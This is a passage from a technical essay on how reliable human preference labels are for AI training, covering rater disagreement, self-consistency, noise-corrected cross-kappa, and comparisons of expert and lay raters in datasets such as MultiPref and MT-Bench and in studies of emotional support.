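Deleting the comparisons on which raters disagree most can, by itself, greatly raise measured agreement. Suppose three people each pick one of HelpSteer3-Preference's six labels at random, scored from −3 to 3 with no zero. If we drop every comparison on which any two labels are more than two points apart, about 28% of comparisons remain, and their weighted kappa is 0.83. Wang and colleagues applied the same two-point limit to the three closest labels and got 0.890. They treat values above 0.8 as a sign of strong reliability, though they attribute part of the result to the filter. Their raters were surely not guessing, but random labels could have passed that threshold after filtering. The share of labels that the filter removed would be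 more informative than the kappa.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues examined the unfiltered labels to find out what raters disagreed about. They selected every pair of responses on which raters disagreed about which was better, except pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, at least one rater clearly preferred one response and at least one other clearly preferred the alternative.

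The 39% and 24% are hard to compare because MultiPref has four raters per pair and HelpSteer2 usually has three, and each extra rater makes disagreement more likely. The figures also don't show that people's tastes differ, because mistakes alone could produce this much disagreement. If each rater independently picked the worse response by mistake 12% of the time, four raters would split on 40% of pairs and three raters on 32%.

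The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What the raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
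| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a risk justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should decline a task as beyond it | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
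| Two refusals | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The two zeros for HelpSteer2 probably reflect its prompts more than its raters, who had instructions to flag unsafe content.

The three coders agreed moderately well. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when their lists of causes had to match exactly, and alpha was 0.68 and 0.62 with credit for partial matches. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the frequency of each cause that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater mistakes. They also show that the scores from ordinary reward models don't reflect these disagreements.

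The conclusion goes further than the method allows. The coders inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the raters. The list of causes leaves out careless rating, since "errors" means errors in the responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder who looks for such a difference to explain a disagreement will usually find one. A fairer test would mix in pairs on which all the raters agreed, without telling the coders which pairs those were. If length seemed just as important in the pairs they agreed on, the table would describe how responses differ rather than why raters disagree about them.

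Raters' explanations offer some evidence, but it is hard to use. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected a written reason with each comparison, and a language model found stylistic factors such as politeness in only 5.9% of them. That figure excludes length and complexity, which were counted separately, so it doesn't contradict the 44% in the table. The raters also had guidance to focus on substance, which may have affected their written reasons more than their choices.

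### Do raters agree with themselves?

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, or because either of them might have answered differently on another day. To find out which, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets rarely include these repeated questions.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own choices. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they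 had called it "slightly better".

With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because only ten people took part. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample. Moving from a preference to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so the 24 inconsistent cases were not all reversals.

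Even so, the figure suggests how much disagreement ordinary inconsistency can explain. Suppose a rater leans towards one response in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. Two separate attempts by this rater would match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Two people with the same leanings and the same inconsistency would also match on 68%, so agreement of around 70% between two people is compatible with identical tastes. To show that tastes differ, a study has to find that people agree with others less often than with themselves on the same items. Comparing the 68% with the 72% from the Reddit summaries would not show this, because the tasks have little in common.

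Raters are also sometimes willing to change a choice right after making it. When an MT-Bench rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation.

### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

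Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of inconsistency call for different treatment. Sometimes a rater has no preference and answers only because the form requires it, which psychologists call a *non-attitude*. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A *genuine preference* reflects a view the rater already held, so it should stay the same after a delay or a change of wording.

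Their examples come from PRISM, where some people happened to score the same exchange more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100, which don't seem to express any coherent opinion. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

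The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as misreading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that most preference labels express non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classed a rating as a non-attitude if they judged that the content gave nobody a reason to have a preference, so a rating of a bland greeting was always likely to be classed as one.

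The distinction is still useful because a constructed preference contains some information about what people want, and a label from someone with no preference contains none. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. The harder case is a rater who responds to features that shouldn't matter. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, and a reworded version of the same request 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

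Their finding that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels is weaker evidence than it first appears that raters lack preferences. The inconsistency score compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts, and doesn't use repeated ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy problems from severe ones can therefore look inconsistent.

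The filter also removed half the raters, and the researchers then simulated majority votes of five. Compared with votes drawn from all the raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some verdicts would probably change with any new draw of five people. The two halves' mean ratings differ by 13 points, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about half that.

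Raters with lower inconsistency scores rated prompts as more harmful (correlation −0.65). Excluding raters with high inconsistency scores would make the majority stricter, whether or not those raters had real opinions.

### How the question changes the answer

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B but give B the higher score. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether this reversal affects preference labels. Their students scored each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses directly. Two students labelled each pair.

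Students agreed about as often when they scored outputs as when they compared them directly. When the researchers inferred a winner or a tie from the scores, two students matched on 54% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.38. With direct comparison, they matched on 59%, with a kappa of 0.40. But direct comparison led to opposite winners on 19% of pairs, compared with 14% for scores, because scores more often ended in a tie.

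The individual labels changed much more than the averages. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by the same student's scores only 60% of the time, hardly more often than it matched another student's direct choice. Kappa was 0.50 for the same student, somewhat higher than between students, because fewer of the mismatches were complete reversals. The sets of pairs that caused large disagreements overlapped by only about a quarter between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item. Careless mistakes would also produce a low overlap, because a mistake in one session is unlikely to recur in the next. The students never repeated the same format, so these results can't separate the two explanations.

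Splitting one question into two can raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, but 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. This is probably because raters giving an overall preference must also decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and people decide that differently. With separate questions, the developer still has to make that trade-off when combining the two labels.

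A forced choice can also create a disagreement between people who would be content with either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which one person may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For each of 107 prompts on local issues, they asked three people from a pool of 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses was acceptable. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response.

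The researchers interpret this as a consensus that choosing a single winner would hide. But the participants rated 963 responses and called 625 of them (65%) acceptable. If they had approved responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses that did. The 79% therefore reflects how generous the participants were, and doesn't show that they agreed about which responses deserved approval. Their written reasons, which often refer to local customs or practical constraints, are better evidence that they thought about their approvals.

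In 225 of 321 cases in the study, a participant accepted more than one response, which a forced choice would have hidden.

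## How can two pools of raters be compared fairly?

A low rate of agreement between experts and generalists means little until an analyst knows how often raters within each pool agree with one another. Noise within either pool lowers agreement between the pools. If experts and generalists agree on 68% of comparisons, for example, they may have the same leanings but apply them somewhat inconsistently.

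Wong and colleagues designed a method for this problem called cross-replication reliability. Both pools have to label the same items, with at least two labels per item from each pool. The analyst measures agreement between raters from different pools, then divides it by a figure that reflects the agreement within each pool.

### Cross-kappa

*Cross-kappa* is kappa calculated only from pairs of labels with one label from each pool. With two experts and two generalists, each comparison gives four such pairs. In the invented necklace example, both generalists chose the long answer and neither expert did, so none of the four pairs match.

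Cross-kappa is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the share of pairs, each with one expert label and one generalist label for the same comparison, that disagree. De is the share that disagree when the analyst pairs every expert label with every generalist label, regardless of comparison. Suppose experts choose A, tie and B 40%, 20% and 40% of the time, and generalists 50%, 10% and 40%. The probability that a random pair agrees is then 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.38, so De is 0.62. If 40% of the pairs on the same comparison disagree, cross-kappa is 1 − 0.40/0.62 = 0.35.

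No majority label enters the calculation, so the analyst needs no rule for splits. The pools can also have different numbers of raters.

### Correcting for noise

A cross-kappa of 0.35 could come from two consistent pools with different views or from two noisy pools with the same view. To tell these cases apart, Wong and colleagues borrowed a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. It adjusts for *attenuation*, in which errors in two measurements make the correlation between them look weaker than it is.

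Score each label as a number, such as 1 for A, 0 for a tie and −1 for B. A generalist's label is *g* + *u*, where *g* is the average label that the whole generalist pool would give to that comparison and *u* is the individual's departure from it. An expert's label is likewise *x* + *v*. If *u* and *v* are unrelated to each other and to the pool averages, they add nothing to the covariance of the two labels, which is simply the covariance of *g* and *x*. But they do add to the variances:

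variance of a generalist's label = var(*g*) + var(*u*)

The reliability of a generalist's label, *r*g, is var(*g*) divided by this total, and the experts' reliability, *r*x, follows in the same way. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so:

observed correlation = correlation of *g* and *x* × √(*r*g × *r*x)

Dividing both sides by the square root recovers the correlation between the two pools' average views. Wong and colleagues replaced the observed correlation with cross-kappa and the reliabilities with the kappas within each pool:

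normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa within pool 1 × kappa within pool 2)

The substitution works because kappa equals the correlation when there are two labels and both pools use each label at the same rate. The same is true of weighted kappa with quadratic weights on an ordered scale. If experts record many more ties than generalists, kappa only approximates the correlation, and normalised cross-kappa can fall below 1 for that reason alone.

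Biologists use the same correction. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* applies it to two noisy measurements on each side, like a comparison of two experts with two generalists, and combines all four correlations between the two sides.

### What the assumption of uncorrelated errors rules out

Spearman assumed that the errors are unrelated. Suppose raters tend to favour the response they see first. If the software picks one random order for both experts and another for both generalists, the raters in each pool share an error that has nothing to do with expertise. This raises agreement within each pool but not between the pools, so normalised cross-kappa falls below 1 even if the pools are identical.

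If all four raters see the responses in the same order, a habit of favoring one position raises agreement among all of them and makes the pools look more alike than they are. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* gives the algebra for errors that two variables share. Such an error adds its variance to the covariance instead of dropping out. Developers can avoid both problems by randomizing the order separately for each rater.

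The correction does not remove a persistent error shared by a whole pool, because that error is part of *g* or *x*. If experts and generalists both trust a confident tone, normalised cross-kappa can be 1.0 even when both pools are wrong.

### Three cases

| Kappa within pool 1 | Kappa within pool 2 | Cross-kappa | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
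| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

In the top row, experts agree with generalists as much as they agree with each other, so there is no sign of a difference between the pools. In the middle row, members of each pool agree well with one another but only half as well with members of the other pool, and noise can't explain that gap. The bottom row has the lowest cross-kappa, mostly because the second pool is noisy, but the pools' average views are much closer than in the middle row.

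Both kappas in the formula's denominator matter. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares one expert with crowdworkers on hate speech. The expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, higher than the crowdworkers' 0.47 with one another. That can happen when the expert is much less noisy. Even if the expert and the crowd had the same average view, the expert's reliability would have to be 0.65²/0.47 = 0.90, which can't be checked with only one expert. The two figures also come from different numbers of items, 120 and 1,200.

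*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides agreement within a group by agreement between its members and everyone else, so a value above 1 suggests a distinct shared view. Its data includes 350 chatbot conversations that 104 people all rated for safety. The ratio was 1.07 for men and 0.92 for women, but each ratio includes only one group's internal agreement. The normalised value, which includes both, is 0.175 / √(0.187 × 0.160) = 1.01. Men's ratings were slightly less noisy than women's, and the two groups' average views were about the same.

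Wong and colleagues suggest that an analyst comparing a crowd with experts might divide cross-kappa by the experts' kappa alone. If the experts are the first pool in the bottom row, the result is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, compared with 0.87 for the usual version. It is lower because this version does not correct for noise in the generalists' ratings. That makes sense for a developer deciding whether one generalist can replace one expert, but it gives little evidence about whether raters in the two pools want different things.

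### Results from three cities

Wong and colleagues tested the method on nearly four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same platform and form to mark which of 30 emotions they saw, or that they were unsure. At most two people per city rated each video.

| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
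| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Shame | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.02, 0.44 | 0.21 | 2.31 |

The cross-kappa for awe was very low, at 0.08, but agreement within each city was hardly higher, so the cities look fairly similar after the correction. For contentment, raters agreed with others in their own city at a level many projects would accept, but with raters in the other city no more than expected by chance. Readers could not have seen this difference from either city's kappa alone.

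Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement of the three cities for all 31 labels, yet often agreed poorly with the other two. The kappas don't show why. Its raters may have understood some of the words differently from raters in the other cities, or they may have had something in common that was unrelated to the videos, which would break the assumption about errors. Wong and colleagues warn that when a crowd agrees far more than a trusted pool does, the cause may be collusion or oversimplified guidelines.

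### How precise is the corrected figure?

The value of 2.31 for shame is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Mexico City's kappa for shame was 0.02, and dividing by the square root of a number so close to zero magnifies any error in it. Seven of the dataset's 93 normalised values are above 1, though four of those are below 1.1.

Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated noisy psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80. Spearman's correction produced estimates from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them exceeded 1. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, lists reporting a value above 1 as 1.0 as an option, but that hides a useful sign that the estimate is unstable.

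A confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the within-pool figures as well as in cross-kappa. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) compared standard intervals, which treat the reliabilities as exactly known, with corrected intervals that include their uncertainty. In a demanding simulation with a true correlation of 0.90, reliabilities of 0.60 and non-normal data, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 52% to 82% of the time, compared with 87% to 92% for the corrected intervals.

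Moss's formula is for correlations, but it gives a rough idea of how precise the three worked cases are. Suppose every kappa in those cases has a standard error of 0.05.

| Normalised cross-kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.87 | 0.51 to 1.23 |

Only the middle case settles whether the pools differ. In the other two, the pools could be identical or different. An analyst who has the individual labels can do better by resampling prompts or raters, as for a single kappa, and recalculating the whole ratio each time.

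### How often do unanimous pairs contradict each other by chance?

Instead of calculating kappa, some studies count *winner reversals*, which are items on which two pools name opposite responses as better. Both experts can choose A and both generalists B even when all four raters are trying to judge the same thing, so a reversal is not necessarily strong evidence that the pools differ, even if each pool is unanimous.

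Suppose one response really is better, there is no tie option, and each of the four raters independently picks it with probability *a*. A pair is unanimous if both raters are right, with probability *a*², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)². Both pairs are therefore unanimous with probability [*a*² + (1 − *a*)²]². They contradict each other if the experts are right and the generalists wrong, or the reverse, with a total probability of 2*a*²(1 − *a*)². Among items where both pairs are unanimous, the share of reversals is:

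2*a*²(1 − *a*)² / [*a*² + (1 − *a*)²]²

| Accuracy of each rater (*a*) | Reversals by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% |

Jha found that the two pools preferred opposite responses in 9.2% of the MultiPref comparisons where each pool was unanimous. Four interchangeable raters, each about 80% accurate, would produce a rate close to this.

The accuracy, *a*, is usually unknown, but under the same assumptions an analyst can calculate it from raw agreement, which equals *a*² + (1 − *a*)². This method tends to underestimate chance reversals because items vary in difficulty. If half the items are obvious and half are toss-ups, two raters agree on 75% of them, and the formula predicts reversals on 5.6% of unanimous items. The true share is 10%, because nearly all the chance reversals come from the toss-ups.

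### Regrouping the raters

An analyst can regroup the same four raters as a control, without estimating accuracy or difficulty. Two experts and two generalists can be split into mixed pairs, each with one expert and one generalist, in two ways. The analyst counts how often two mixed pairs are each unanimous but contradict each other, and compares this with how often the expert pair and the generalist pair do the same.

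Suppose two experts and two generalists compare outputs A and B, and two raters choose each. The raters can split this way in three groupings, one with the experts against the generalists and two with an expert and a generalist on each side. If pool membership makes no difference, each grouping should account for about a third of the even splits. Out of 600 even splits, about 200 would then be reversals, in which both experts choose one output and both generalists choose the other. If there are instead 300 reversals and 150 splits in each mixed grouping, chance explains about 150 of the reversals, and the other half reflect a difference between the pools.

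Difficult items don't distort this comparison, because every grouping uses the same labels on the same items. MultiPref has the individual labels needed for the comparison, but Jha reported reversal rates without making it.

Even with this control, an excess of reversals can arise because one pool is noisier, rather than because the pools differ in taste. Suppose both pools are judging the same truth, and experts are right 90% of the time and generalists 70%. The pools then reverse each other on 7.8% of all items, compared with 3.8% for each mixed grouping. Normalised cross-kappa separates the two explanations here. If A and B are equally often the better response, kappa is 0.64 within the experts, 0.16 within the generalists and 0.32 between them, so the normalised value is 0.32 / √(0.64 × 0.16) = 1. An excess of reversals therefore suggests that one pool is noisier if the normalised value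 is near 1, and that the pools' average views differ if it is well below 1.

One unusual rater who labels hundreds of comparisons can also make two pools appear to differ. Prabhakaran and colleagues address this by shuffling raters between groups, keeping each rater's labels together. They recalculate agreement after each shuffle and check how often the random groups give a value as extreme as the real one. The same test would work for experts and generalists. Shuffling would leave some comparisons with three "experts" and one "generalist", but cross-kappa can handle uneven numbers.

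### Tie-breaking rules and small pools

Comparing majority labels is riskier than comparing individual ones, because the rule for handling split votes can determine the result. Jha tried several rules on all 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref. When Jha counted every split within a pool as a tie, the pools chose opposite winners on 2.5% of comparisons. When a vote for A outranked a vote for B, and either outranked a tie, they chose opposite winners on 29.8%.

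The second rule produces so many reversals because the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons. If one chose A and the other B, the rule records A for the expert pool, which then contradicts any generalists who chose B. Ranking A above a tie and a tie above B gave a reversal rate of 16.8%, while the opposite order gave 9.4%. The order matters because raters in MultiPref chose B more often than A.

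Jha's preferred figure of 9.2% does not depend on these rules because it uses only the 2,885 comparisons where both pools were unanimous. The 2.5% figure counts the same reversals, about 265, as a share of 10,461. A study that reports a reversal rate therefore has to state the denominator.

Using larger pools doesn't by itself make a comparison fair. *Agreement Between Two Independent Groups of Raters* (Vanbelle and Albert, 2009) compared 11 medical experts with 39 students on 34 questions about how new information changes a diagnosis. The average weighted kappa between an expert and a student was 0.35. Comparing each group's most common answer gave a kappa of 0.60 on the 32 questions where both groups had one. Requiring more than half of each group to agree on an answer raised it to 0.82 but left only 18 questions. Stricter rules make the groups look more alike because they discard questions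 on which members of the same group disagree.

Vanbelle and Albert proposed an index that keeps every question and divides the agreement between groups by the maximum possible given the variation within each group. It gave 0.72. The index is unsuitable for MultiPref because its estimate of that maximum includes each rater's agreement with themselves. These self-pairings matter little with 39 students, but they make up half of all pairings with two raters. For two identical pools of two raters, with forced choices, equally difficult items and a kappa of 0.5, the index would be about 0.53 instead of 1. Normalised cross-kappa avoids this bias because it only compares different people.

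Analysts also have to use the reliability of the same kind of label they are comparing, a point that Wong and Paritosh stress. Suppose single ratings in both pools have a reliability of 0.5, and cross-kappa between individuals in different pools is also 0.5. Dividing the cross-kappa by 0.75, the reliability of three-rater averages, instead of by 0.5 gives 0.67 rather than 1, which wrongly suggests that the pools differ.

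## How far apart are experts and generalists in practice?

The gap depends heavily on the task. Experts and generalists label casual conversation similarly, but they can have opposite average preferences about literary fiction. In several studies with gaps between these two, the generalists agree so little with one another that noise could account for much of the difference.

### Contradictions in MultiPref

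MultiPref allows the largest comparison. Jha looked at the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other, and found that the pools gave different labels on 23.6% of them. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items, and on 14.4% one pool recorded a tie while the other chose a winner. When Jha included items on which a pool was split, the share with different labels was between 36.6% and 49.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

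Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because raters tend to be unanimous on easier items. It may be a minimum for how often the pools' labels conflict, but some of those conflicts happen by chance. The formula for chance reversals applies to items where both pools chose a winner. About 415 items had a tie on one side, which leaves at most 2,470, and reversals make up at least 10.7% of these. Four interchangeable raters with an ordinary level of agreement, each 80% accurate, would produce 11%. The reversals are therefore about as common as they would be if the pools did not differ.

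Jha reports neither the regrouping control nor the crowdworkers' agreement with one another, which normalised cross-kappa requires, so the published figures don't allow a better test. They do give a rough upper limit on how often the crowdworkers agreed with one another. The experts were unanimous on 49.9% of all items, and both pools were unanimous on 27.6%. If items that are easy for experts also tend to be easy for crowdworkers, the crowdworkers were unanimous on at most 0.276 / 0.499 = 55% of items, slightly above the experts' rate.

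Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 unanimous items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups have some claim to expertise, yet they contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did, so the MultiPref figure looks less like an effect of expertise. The 8.5% rate is also lower than the rate for any two MT-Bench raters, who picked opposite winners about 13% of the time according to the figures of Zheng and colleagues. Unanimity is probably weaker evidence of agreement in MT-Bench, where about 84% of items qualified, compared with 28% in MultiPref, most likely because many items had only one rater from a group and so counted as unanimous for that group automatically.

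If noise caused most of the conflicts, they should be more common when two models are close in quality. Jha divided the items into thirds by the gap between the models, and the pools' labels differed on 48.1% of items in the third with the smallest gaps, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the third with the largest. This seems to count against noise, but the gap between two models' average quality is a poor guide to how hard one comparison is, because a weak model can answer an easy question as well as a strong model can. The rates also include items on which a pool was split, so they depend partly on the tie-breaking rule.

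### Does the choice of pool change a ranking?

Experts and generalists ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, and both groups of MT-Bench raters agreed on the order of its six models. On MultiPref, the order was the same under four of the five ways of handling ties that Jha tried. Under the fifth, which ranked a vote for A above a tie and a tie above a vote for B, four of the six models changed places. Jha attributes this to the dataset having 1.78 votes for B for every vote for A, because the reverse rule did not change the order.

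Experts and crowdworkers ranked the models in the same order partly by luck. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The two closest models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeated the ranking on random resamples of the items, at least one model changed place 28% of the time.

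A longer ranking would be less stable. If ten models covered the same range of win rates, neighbours would be about 2.2 points apart. The standard deviation of the difference between two models' shifts is 2.6 points, so each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The probability of at least one swap would be 0.86 for ten models and 0.9997 for twenty. Jha considers these figures low for real leaderboards, where models are often bunched together.

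New labels from the same pool would also swap some models in the ranking, and Jha doesn't estimate how many. Each model appears in about 3,500 MultiPref comparisons. Under the rule used for the ranking, the pools chose opposite winners on 29.8% of items, and on another 15.1% only one pool recorded a tie. If all these differences were random, each win rate would shift by about 1 percentage point, and at least one of ten models would change rank about 40% of the time.

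The observed shift of 1.9 points is larger than that, which is some evidence that the pools differ systematically, although it comes from only six models. The difference could arise because one pool is noisier, rather than because their tastes differ. Noisier labels pull every win rate towards 50%, which lowers the win rates of strong models and raises those of weak ones.

### Emotional support

In studies of emotional support, generalists agree with one another much less than experts do. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model responded to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. The researchers measured how far each response soothed the writer, reframed the situation or endorsed the writer's account of it. "They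 clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement because it treats the writer's guess about someone's motives as fact.

Two people from a university counselling programme coded 60 responses. Ninety-four American adults, recruited online, used a simplified form to code a set that included the same 60, with about three people per response. Both counsellors found 30 instances of endorsement, counting up to three kinds per response. A majority of the lay raters found 18 of these (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%). Where both counsellors said endorsement was absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. For soothing, lay majorities found 86% of the instances but agreed it was absent only 59% of the time.

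Chi and colleagues conclude that lay evaluation has a blind spot for endorsement. The agreement within each group suggests another explanation:

| Behaviour | Between two counsellors | Between two lay raters | Between the groups' averages | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1.19 |

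The last column applies the same correction as normalised cross-kappa. The study compares averages of about three lay raters and two counsellors, so the correction uses the reliability of those averages, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula. For endorsement, the reliability is 0.21 for the lay average and 0.57 for the counsellor average, so the corrected figure is 0.41 / √(0.21 × 0.57) = 1.19.

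Noise could therefore explain the whole gap on endorsement, the behaviour the paper singles out. The average lay rating matched the average counsellor rating about as well as one counsellor matched the other. For soothing and reframing, some difference seems to remain after the correction. All three corrected figures are rough because they combine weighted kappas with intraclass correlations. The lay raters' 0.08 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.19, which alone would allow a corrected figure for endorsement of 0.84 or higher.

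A developer who relies on three lay raters will miss many endorsements. Hiring more raters for each response will help only if the misses come from noise rather than a blind spot the raters share.

Lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although the friend's responses contained more endorsement and less reframing. The study therefore shows that helpfulness ratings are a poor way to detect endorsement. The counsellors coded behaviours and did not rate helpfulness, so the study does not show that experts would have preferred different responses.

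Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions in all, drawn from three existing ways of measuring empathy and a fourth that the researchers introduced. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd. (The paper's discussion puts the second figure at 0.20, but its detailed results give 0.33.)

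Noise could explain much of this gap too. If one expert's reliability is 0.58, the reliability of three experts combined is about 0.81. Even if the crowd and the experts had the same average view, a crowd reliability of 0.33² / 0.81 = 0.13 would produce a kappa of 0.33. A reliability of 0.13 is low, but within the range for the lay raters in the table.

The crowd's ratings were also higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. For example, when someone responded to a problem with "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts marked it as dismissive, but one crowdworker saw it as validating and another as a sign of understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Kumar and colleagues think that crowdworkers give speakers credit for good intentions. Careless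 ratings near the middle of the scale would also raise the crowd's average wherever the experts' ratings were low.

For some questions, the people who had asked for support also rated how they felt about it. On six of nine such questions, crowdworkers' ratings matched the recipients' more closely than the experts' ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. So although the experts agreed more with one another, they were not better at estimating how recipients felt. Kumar and colleagues point out that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would inflate the agreement between them.

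### When the two groups answer different questions

Expert and lay ratings can correlate weakly even when the groups don't disagree. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), experts and abuse survivors rated chatbots' advice about problems such as spyware on a phone or a former partner taking over an account. The survivors did not give significantly higher ratings to responses that the experts had judged perfect.

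The researchers found the lay group, 114 people with experience of this kind of abuse, by screening 1,133 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. The group knew more than most people about living with a controlling partner but were not experts in security. The experts were members of the research team, which includes people who help survivors at specialised clinics.

The experts rated the advice for accuracy, completeness and safety, while the survivors rated how confident they would be in following it and how difficult it would be to follow. Advice can be easy to follow but ineffective; for example, a survivor could confidently install a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, and still have spyware on their phone. The experts found 21 cases in which a chatbot recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or harassment.

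The statistical test could also easily have missed even a moderate link between the expert and survivor ratings. The experts judged only 22 responses perfect, and the researchers split these by chatbot before comparing them. Three or four survivors rated each response, and the survivors agreed poorly with one another, with an intraclass correlation below 0.4.

Survivors and experts differ more clearly in their ratings of the four chatbots. Survivors were most confident about following advice from Aimee, a chatbot designed for victims of partner abuse, and found it the least difficult. The experts rated 74% of Aimee's responses unsafe, the highest share of the four, so a developer who used only the survivors' ratings would have picked the chatbot that worried the experts most. Survivors did consider danger, though. Their written comments raised the risk of retaliation by an abuser 72 times,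 and missing warnings about escalation were among the experts' most frequent complaints.

### Opposite preferences in fiction

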